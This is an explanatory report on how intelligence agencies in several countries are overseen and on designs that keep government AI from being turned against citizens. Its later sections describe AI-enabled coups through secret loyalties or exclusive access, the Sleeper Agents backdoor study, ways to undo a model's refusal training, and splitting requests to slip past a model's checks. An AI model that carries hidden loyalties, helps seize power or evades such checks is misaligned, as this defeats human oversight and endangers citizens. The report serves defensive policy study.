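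A February 2023 ruling on police software may matter even more for AI. The court struck down rules in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link and analyse large amounts of data they already held. It treated this as an intrusion separate from collecting the data, because analysis can reveal things about a person that no single record shows, and it warned that self-learning systems could make the intrusion worse. The ruling did not concern intelligence agencies, but if judges extended it to them, an agency could not defend a profile of someone merely by showing that it had obtained each item lawfully.

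### Britain's double approval

Britain had replaced its old system before the Strasbourg court condemned it. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must consider an interception warrant necessary and proportionate, and then a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision. In urgent cases, the minister can act alone, and the judge has three working days to confirm or refuse the warrant.

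The same two people approve bulk interception, which must mainly target communications of people outside the British Islands. An analyst needs a further warrant, also approved by both, to read the intercepted messages of someone inside the islands. If Laura's machine shop were in Leeds instead of Ohio, GCHQ would need that warrant to look up her emails to the broker. American reformers want a similar rule for searches of Section 702 data.

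The British rule has gaps too. It protects Laura because of where she is, so it would not protect a British citizen in Spain. It covers what she wrote but not the records of whom she wrote to and when. It also depends on the criteria an analyst uses to select messages, so it may not apply when a model reads every message and ranks Laura's first.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads both the judges who approve warrants and the inspectors who check how officials used them. A minister told Parliament that this oversight covers more than 600 public authorities and described the commissioner's report for 2024 as positive (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

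In 2023 those authorities made just under 360,000 authorisations across all the powers, and inspectors carried out 386 inspections. Judges refused few applications for the more intrusive powers. *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, from the commissioner's own office, attributes this to careful applications and rigorous judges. The low refusal rate alone is also consistent with deference, because judges apply the principles of judicial review, under which they usually assess whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether they would have made the same one.

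A judge also depends on what the agency discloses. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully kept people's data for years without telling the officials and judges who approved its warrants. The commissioner's office has begun to prepare for similar problems with AI. In spring 2025 it published two documents on public authorities' use of AI, according to its newsletter, IPCO (2025).

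For someone who suspects surveillance, the main difference from America is Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It can examine secret evidence, and complainants do not have to prove that an agency was watching them. But if it finds nothing unlawful, it does not say whether there was any surveillance. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that people outside Britain must also be able to complain about interception carried out in Britain.

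The tribunal can rule against the agencies on a large scale, but only after it learns of a practice. Privacy International brought a case in June 2015, after the government admitted using an obscure 1984 law to gather data in bulk. The tribunal found that the agencies' access to these datasets lacked proper supervision from 1998 to 2015 and violated Article 8 (The Intercept, 2016).

### Personal data for training AI

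A bulk personal dataset contains information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence agencies and are unlikely to become so. Since 2016 a British agency has generally needed a warrant, approved by a minister and a judge, to keep and examine one, even if it bought the data. American agencies decide for themselves how to handle data they have bought.

GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 wanted looser rules, complaining that the safeguards restricted their ability to train AI models, according to Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI*, which relays a Guardian report. The government's independent reviewer supported a lighter system for less private data, provided that a judge approved each dataset or category.

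Britain's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created a system covering data about which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". This could include millions of posts from public internet forums that MI5 might want to use to train a model.

1. An MI5 official decides whether the posts meet the test. Relevant factors include the nature of the data, whether people published it themselves or agreed to its publication, how widely known it is and how others have already used it.
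2. The head of MI5, or an official acting for the head, decides whether keeping and examining the posts is necessary and proportionate. No minister has to approve.
3. A Judicial Commissioner reviews whether the posts meet the privacy test. The judge does not have to review whether MI5 needs them.
4. If a judge has already approved a category that includes such posts, MI5 can skip the third step.
5. The authorisation lasts 12 months, and MI5 can renew it.

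In an urgent case, MI5 can start using a dataset before a judge has decided whether to approve it. If MI5 later finds that part of the dataset is more private than it thought, it must stop using that part as soon as it reasonably can. Each agency reports yearly to a minister on the datasets it holds under these rules, and the minister reports on their categories to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

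A full warrant for a phone directory or an archive of news articles would add paperwork and protect hardly anyone. But the code of practice loosens the test for AI. UK Parliament's *Bulk Personal Datasets*, the government's consultation draft of the code, suggests that how data is used can affect how private it is. Data that would not normally pass the test may pass if the agency uses it solely to develop its capabilities, for instance by building and testing machine learning models. The final code kept this passage.

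This seems hard to justify, because what someone can reasonably expect to stay private does not obviously depend on why a stranger reads it. The best defence is that using a dataset to train a model is less threatening than searching it for suspects. An agency authorised to use a dataset only for development also needs separate authorisation to use it for anything else. But a model can memorise parts of its training data. If MI5 trained a model on private messages and then used it in an investigation, officials might argue that they were using the model, not the dataset. Neither the statute nor the code clearly settles whether that would be allowed.

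The statute does not mention machine learning, so Parliament never voted on the passage about the subject as part of the statute. Privacy International complained in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the draft codes did nothing to reduce the ambiguity of the system or the risk of arbitrary decisions.

### What Privacy International could document

In November 2026, Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation focused on Britain. It relied on leaks, public statements and cryptic procurement notices because the agencies disclose little.

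In July 2025 the British government gave the National Security Strategic Investment Fund an extra £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon Web Services had a contract to host data for Britain's intelligence agencies. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their staff used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find key information in large amounts of data, and that they were training it to test whether their own operations could stay secret.

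The group's larger conclusions are inferences, and it words most of them as such. It says the agencies' AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The agencies' money and computer storage show that they could run such systems, but not that any of them has done so.

According to Horsley, MI5's director general said in 2023 that the agency used machine learning to translate and transcribe intercepted calls, and that AI helped analysts judge whether someone watching extremist videos might become a terrorist. That goes beyond clerical work, but using AI to assess one person is far from profiling a whole population.

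Privacy International also concludes that British agencies use AI with few guardrails, and suspects the same of most others. That conclusion is fair only if "guardrails" means rules written specifically for AI, because the warrant and dataset requirements apply whatever software an agency uses.

### New Zealand's early review

New Zealand's inspector-general, Brendan Horsley, has access to the intelligence agencies' records, so he could review their use of AI without relying on leaks. He covered the domestic security service (NZSIS) and the interception agency (GCSB) while both were still starting to use AI. He first surveyed other countries' rules in 2024, then examined the two agencies' systems in a classified report. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is the public summary of that report.

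He found that both agencies had been cautious. Neither let AI make decisions or based decisions on its outputs. They used it to speed up work such as sorting large, messy collections of data for people to analyse. Staff seemed to understand that a human had to check the results. The agencies had also set up a group of technical and legal experts to write a risk framework and keep a central list of AI systems.

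Horsley still wanted changes because guidance was scattered across the agencies' files and some documents did not explain the risks well. He asked for one current, easy-to-find source of information about each tool. He is also discussing with the agencies how to build independent oversight into their procedures while adoption is still early. A log, for example, is much easier to add before staff depend on a system.

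New Zealand's intelligence law does not mention AI, so legality depends on what an agency does with it. An agency can test a tool on dummy data without authorisation, but it needs a warrant for covert surveillance in a private place. The warrant authorises the intrusion, not the AI as such. This spares lawmakers from rewriting the rules for every new tool. But it could leave a gap if an agency runs a much more powerful model over data it already holds, which is what worried the German court.

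The findings are reassuring, but the public has to take them largely on trust because the summary leaves out technical details. The finding about decisions is also limited, because a model that sorts messages can affect the outcome by putting some where no analyst will look.

In 2024 Horsley reported that the GCSB had hosted a foreign agency's spying system for seven years without telling its minister, according to Newstalk ZB. The Otago Daily Times reported that the GCSB had kept poor records, trained staff badly and could not tell what the system was being used for, including any military targeting. The lack of monitoring meant that the agency might have broken the law.

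Australia's inspector, Jessup, began at about the same time as New Zealand's. In January 2024 he opened an inquiry, on his own initiative, into six agencies' use of AI (Jessup 2024, *Preliminary Inquiry*). According to Horsley's survey, he found that the agencies were integrating AI cautiously, mainly to analyse large and complex data sets.

### Who approves, who audits and who can complain

The table compares the rules for intercepting the communications of people abroad.

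| | United States (Section 702) | Britain | Germany | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The FISC approves the programme for up to a year; NSA analysts choose targets | A minister and a Judicial Commissioner | The Independent Control Council checks the BND's orders | A minister, together with a former judge if the target is a New Zealander |
| Who audits | The Justice Department, the Director of National Intelligence's office and inspectors general | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The Independent Control Council | The Inspector-General |
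| Who can complain | Someone who can show a concrete injury in court | Anyone who suspects surveillance, to the Tribunal | Someone whom the interception probably affects, to the Constitutional Court | New Zealanders, to the Inspector-General |

The countries' approval rules differ less than they seem to. A British judge who approves a bulk warrant does not approve each foreign target, and New Zealand has let its security service add people to a class that has already been approved. Horsley told Newstalk ZB that under such a warrant, someone could come under "maximum surveillance" without anyone outside the service having seen the case for it. Britain's clearest advantages are its rules on bulk datasets and its requirement for an extra warrant to read the messages of someone in Britain.

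America has more institutions that audit its agencies, but several are part of the government they check. A president has also shown that he can remove most of the privacy board's members and dismiss inspectors general overnight. The British commissioner's office both approves and inspects, so its inspectors can see whether an agency did what it told the judge it would. A critic could object that the office is partly checking its own decisions. The commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel should help with AI, but a few specialists cannot test every model that hundreds of authorities use.

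A British government with a majority in Parliament can weaken these safeguards, as one did for some datasets in 2024. The European Court of Human Rights can find that a new law violates the European Convention, but it cannot strike the law down. Its judgment on GCHQ's interception came nearly eight years after Snowden's disclosures.

The contrast with American law is greatest for complaints. The lawyers and journalists who lost *Clapper v. Amnesty International* for lack of standing could have taken a similar complaint to the British tribunal without proving that anyone had read their messages. In 2022 Joe Biden created a comparable route for people in approved foreign countries, including EU members, mainly so that companies could keep sending Europeans' data to America. They can take complaints to a Data Protection Review Court without showing that the NSA was watching them, but Biden's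 order did not give Americans the same right.

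## Designs to stop government AI being turned against citizens

Courts, inspectors and tribunals mostly deal with abuses after they happen. That would be too late if officials used AI to seize power, because they could then dismiss the judges and inspectors. Researchers have therefore proposed building limits into AI systems, and into the organisations that run them, before agencies come to depend on AI.

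### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs help. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out of the building. Within three hours, 190 members had voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for help. They have in mind future systems that surpass people at most tasks, including planning and fighting, and they describe three ways in which a few people could use them:

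1. Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them personally. A human unit might refuse to fire on a crowd, but drones trained to follow the defence minister's orders would fire. Nobody has to hide this loyalty, because obeying the person in charge can look like a normal requirement.
2. Someone who builds the AI trains a secret loyalty into it. The system passes its security tests, works normally in the army for years, and then helps its hidden master take over.
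3. A small group has exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. It uses this AI to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until no rival can stop it.

A president, a general or the head of an AI company could lead an AI-enabled coup. Tom Davidson mainly studies how fast AI could improve and how people might use it to stage a coup, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). No coup of this kind has happened, so the case for worrying depends on how plausible each step towards one is.

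### How plausible the steps are

Human refusal is an unreliable protection. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded even though they all relied on human soldiers. Losing this protection would still matter, since at least some of the failed coups failed because soldiers refused to take part.

No army can yet fight without people to refuel and repair its drones, but plotters would need to automate only part of one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions were enough for some past coups, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

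Holding power is harder than taking it. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and the German army would not fire on them. Civil servants then refused to work for the new rulers, a general strike shut down the city's transport and electricity, and the coup collapsed within days. Plotters with AI would also have to replace such workers or frighten them into working, which would probably take much longer than automating a few military units.

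The idea of secret loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But a loyalty that stays hidden for years, survives updates and recognises the right moment would be much harder to create than a simple reaction to a date, and colleagues of anyone who tried might notice.

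Testers can sometimes find what a developer has hidden. In another Anthropic experiment, in 2025, four teams examined a model that their colleagues had given a secret objective. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only send it questions did not. A government that buys AI without the right to inspect it this closely may therefore miss a hidden loyalty.

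Exclusive access is the least convincing danger at present, because several companies make models of similar ability. The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic. But outsiders do not know what unreleased or classified models can do, and a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this effect as it applies to rival countries.

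A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI while it seized power, and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI's aims differed from what its makers intended, it could then take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

The argument is most useful for deciding which jobs a government should be slow to automate, above all those of people who would be needed to carry out an unlawful order. It doesn't show that an AI-enabled coup is likely, and nobody has a sound way to calculate the odds. Lesser abuses, such as spying on the opposition before an election, would need far less advanced AI.

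### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Governments could require AI to refuse illegal orders to act against citizens. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users loyally, but only within the law. An agent without this limit, which they call an "AI henchman", might obey the law when its user risked getting caught, but would break it whenever that looked worthwhile.

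Older proposals usually had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language. An agent could look up the law before acting, track changes to it and consult a human lawyer about hard cases. It would not have to follow every law with equal rigour, since the ban on murder and the limits in the Constitution matter much more than the rules on jaywalking.

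They most want this limit in government, because officials who break the law can go to prison or lose a lawsuit, and software can't. In their example, a prisoner will go blind without daily medicine, and a warden forges a doctor's note to stop it as punishment for disrespect. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison does the same thing, he can't sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law. If the state has strong immunity from lawsuits, he may get nothing.

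O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agencies test an AI agent before giving it a sensitive job, and use it only if it reaches a minimum score for obeying the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that the agent must obey the law even when told not to. Courts could also cancel decisions made by agents that had not passed the test. A more ambitious idea is to build chips that run only certified agents.

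Such a system would be most useful against orders that are plainly illegal, such as attacking a legislature or tapping phones without a warrant. It could fail in several ways:

- Training may not work. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that present methods often fail, and Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines this technical weakness in detail. A model might obey the law during a test and break it later.
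- Someone may remove the limit. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse requests. An agency that runs a model on its own computers holds the weights.
- The abuse may be legal. A law-following model would not refuse to profile Americans from bought data if the law allowed it.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a government would be wise to avoid these problems by keeping AI out of sensitive work altogether. They argue that citizens would lose better services, foreign rivals would use AI anyway, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI. These are good reasons to use AI in some government work, but not to let it command troops or run a prison.

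The proposal also partly answers the Pentagon's complaint that suppliers impose their own values. In 2024, critics accused Google of building its politics into its products after Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Because elected legislators write the law and courts settle disputes about it, the government has more reason to accept a refusal based on law than one based on a company's opinions.

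Law-following AI is still mainly a research proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 30 contributors, calls it only a "plausibly desirable" technology.

### Limits on the people who give the orders

Because a model's training can fail or someone can undo it, other designs limit the officials who control the model.

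#### Approval by several officials

An agency could require several people to approve a dangerous use of AI, such as a search of the whole population's data or a change to a model's limits. Software can enforce this by dividing the digital key among them. Similarly, no officer on an American missile crew can launch alone. But the crew only carries out a launch order, which the president can give without anyone's consent.

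How well this works depends on the officials and on the exact rule. The table gives the chance that an unlawful order gets through if each official decides independently.

| Rule | Each official has a 20% chance of approving | Each official has a 70% chance of approving |
|---|---|---|
| One official approves | 20% | 70% |
| Three named officials must all approve | 0.8% | 34% |
| Any three of five officials must approve | 6% | 84% |

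When most officials are compliant, requiring approval from any three of five is less safe than requiring it from a single official, because a plotter can choose the three who will agree. If one leader appoints all the officials and can dismiss them, they may also decide alike, and three approvals then give little more protection than one. At least one approval should therefore come from someone outside that leader's control, as when a British judge reviews a minister's warrant.

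#### Logs that reveal tampering

A log of each user's requests to a model is useful only if nobody can secretly change it. A program can give every entry a "hash", a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes an entry, its code and all the codes after it change too. The agency sends the latest code to an inspector general and a court each day. The code reveals none of the log's contents, but it lets them detect any later change to the entries it covers.

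A chain of codes protects against officials who destroy evidence, but it cannot show that the log was complete in the first place. Even a perfect chain would not have exposed the unrecorded searches that agents made with the FBI's filter. Overseers also need the right to read the log and enough staff to do so. Because the log would contain the names of people under surveillance, the overseers' use of it should also be recorded.

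#### Access for more than one branch of government

Congress and the courts could have their own access to the models the executive uses. Congressional auditors could then test a model for religious bias without relying on the agency that uses it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend sharing the best systems among several groups and buying AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If one supplier had built a secret loyalty into its system, the other suppliers' systems might still be sound.

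Each additional user of a government AI system makes theft or a leak more likely. The executive also controls most security clearances and classified computers, so it could delay Congress's access until it was no longer useful. A Congress led by the president's allies might never test the system. Congress should be able to inspect the system but not use it in operations, because the Constitution does not let Congress carry out the laws it passes.

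#### Protection for whistleblowers

Protected whistleblowing gives employees a safe way to take secret evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector or a congressional committee. It can expose abuses that leave no trace in a log. Federal law forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who follow the proper procedure, but gives them no general right to sue if their bosses punish them.

Because automation leaves fewer people to notice an abuse, an agency could also design a model to report unlawful orders on its own initiative. A faulty model might report innocent officials or send secrets to the wrong place, so a human inspector with a security clearance would have to check each report before anyone acted on it.

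#### Powers that expire

A law can give a new power an end date, after which an agency must stop using it unless someone renews it. This helps prevent emergency powers from becoming permanent. The design works badly if the person who uses the power can also renew it. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. For more than four decades, presidents have extended the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

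Section 702 expires unless Congress votes to renew it, which is a stronger check. But when it lapsed in June 2026, collection continued under orders that last until March 2027. For AI, the law could also require a system's technical access to the data to end on the same day as the agency's legal authority. This cut-off would be dangerous during an attack, so a court might need the power to grant a short extension.

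#### Testers who do not collect intelligence

The NSA sets the tests used to decide which new models the government examines, and it also gathers intelligence. An agency with both roles may be tempted to overlook a feature that makes a model good at finding people. A separate testing body would not have this conflict of interest. It could examine the government's own systems for hidden loyalties and test whether they can be made to carry out illegal orders.

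Congress made a similar separation in 1974, when it took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, out of the Transportation Department. This left investigators freer to criticise the department's regulators. The experiment with the four teams suggests that an AI testing body would need access to weights and training data. It would also have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay far more. Even outside the intelligence agencies, it would not be independent if the president could dismiss its head at will.

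### An intelligence chief or a civilian in charge

The president has put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, whose charter covers domestic accidents as well as foreign threats. The practical arguments for this choice are that the director sees secret reports on foreign AI, can bring 18 agencies together, already has staff with clearances, and has no spies or police of his own to send after anyone.

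The main objection to sending reports of AI accidents to the director who sets priorities for US intelligence agencies is that the reports may contain private information about Americans. Companies may withhold details, and citizens have reason to worry about how the agencies will use what is reported. The director's office also works mostly in secret, so the public would see little of how it treated careless or favoured companies.

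A civilian department could hold public hearings and publish more of its findings, but it might be weak. The director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lost his job after four days, and an office that depends on companies' cooperation can become too friendly with them. An body tied to an intelligence agency can still do protective work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and it advises hospitals and businesses.

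The history of nuclear energy supports civilian leadership but also shows its limits. In 1946 Congress transferred the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian commission. The commission kept a great deal secret, and it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974.

The best arrangement is probably for a civilian lead to receive accident reports and answer to Congress in public, while the intelligence director supplies information about foreign AI. The civilian's office could pass on signs of a foreign attack after removing personal data that the intelligence agencies do not need. This would be slower than having one office do everything, but an urgent warning could go to both offices at once, with the details to follow.

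### A government superintelligence project

These questions would become much more serious if the government built superintelligence itself. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI wanted such a project to have strong protection against foreign spies and sabotage, ways to contain an AI that its makers might not be able to control, and oversight of the people running the project.

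The first two controls would also help citizens. Vetting staff and securing equipment make it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty, and containment limits the harm from a model that disobeys. But these measures close the project to outsiders. A few people would then have exclusive access to the most powerful AI, one of the conditions Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, and oversight would have to make up for the exclusion of outsiders.

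Existing secrecy rules would make that difficult. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive work in "special access programs". Patell and Guest explain that the Defense Secretary can "waive" normal reporting for one of these programs, so that only the chair, the senior minority member and a couple of staff on each relevant committee learn about it. None of them could easily ask an outside expert whether a model was safe.

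Patell and Guest suggest banning waivers for programmes derived from AI. They also suggest recording and auditing any removal of a model's limits, letting as few people as possible use the unrestricted version, and having a public process for changing the model's rules. They want to reassure foreign governments that America would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but these rules would also make it harder to use the project against Americans.

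They also point out that even if an AI system reliably refuses unlawful orders, a successor it helps to build may not, so overseers would have to test every generation. Training a system to pass on its limits permanently would also be risky, because people might then be unable to correct a mistake in those limits.

### Who decides what the law means

An army depends on obedience, and an AI system that refuses orders limits the chain of command. If it refuses a lawful order by mistake, people could die. NSPM-11 also requires AI to follow the objectives people set for it and let them correct it.

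American military law presumes that orders are lawful, but a soldier must refuse one that is clearly criminal. Lieutenant William Calley said he had acted on orders when his men killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, but a court martial convicted him of murder. An AI model could follow a similar rule, refusing clearly illegal orders, stopping to ask a person about doubtful ones, and obeying the rest.

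Someone would still have to decide what the law requires in doubtful cases. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner would not break the law against torture. The office later withdrew the main opinion behind this advice. A model that deferred to the office would have accepted the advice. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could lawfully require a model to reject it.

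A model that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it in thousands of places at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the model predict how a court would rule, leaving out improper influences such as the chance of bribing a judge or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so there may be little to base a prediction on.

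Courts could also settle disputes about the models directly. A single trial judge who could change how every government system behaved would have enormous power and come under great pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest panels of trial judges drawn at random from around the country. Such panels would be fairer, but too slow for a ship under missile attack, so defensive systems would need rules that lawyers had approved beforehand.

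A constitutional crisis would be harder still, because two people might claim to be the lawful president. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI could stay out of such a dispute and leave it to human forces. Staying out might help whichever side already had more troops, but those troops would at least be people who could refuse orders.

A model that can refuse orders conflicts less with the chain of command if the government keeps enough trained people to do the work without it. When the model refuses, a commander can still order soldiers or officials to do the job, and they can judge the order for themselves. An agency that had replaced all of them would have to either let the model block orders or use one that always obeys.

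Suppliers also need a clear rule. After the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, a company that added refusals on its own might risk a supply-chain designation. Congress could remove most of that risk with a statute that requires the refusals and specifies who may change them.

### An order to monitor journalists

Suppose a newspaper reveals that a new missile failed its secret tests. A White House adviser tells the FBI to find the source by monitoring 40 journalists who cover the military. The FBI is to buy their phones' location records and have an AI model combine these with the journalists' public posts to list the officials they have probably met.

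Leaking classified information can be a crime, so the order has a legitimate purpose, and the agencies believe they may buy such data without a warrant. A law-following model that accepted this view would probably comply. It should refuse if the adviser wrote that he wanted to punish the newspaper for its criticism, but a careful adviser would not write that. He could also split the work into separate requests, one for the phones seen at the newspaper's office, another for the journalists' home addresses, and a third to match the two. Each might look routine to a model without access to the others.

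An independent tester could try the same trick before the FBI started using the model. If the model failed to connect the requests, the FBI could have the system check related requests together or have a person review every search involving the press.

If such searches needed approval from the FBI's chief lawyer, a senior Justice Department official and a judge, the two officials might go along with the White House. Their department's rules would be a weak obstacle, because an attorney general can change them. In April 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak cases. The judge does not work for the president, and could ask why the FBI needs to follow 40 people when only 60 officials had seen the test results.

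If the judge approved a narrower search for 30 days, the FBI would have to explain to the judge what it had found before continuing past that. Congressional staff with access to the log could check whether the names the FBI had searched for included journalists. An FBI analyst might avoid these checks by copying the data to another computer and running a downloaded model there. If the FBI still employed enough people for a colleague to notice, that colleague could report it to the inspector general.

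The FBI could also look for the source without monitoring any journalists. It could check which of the 60 officials had opened or copied the test results, interview them, and ask for a warrant if the evidence pointed to one of them.
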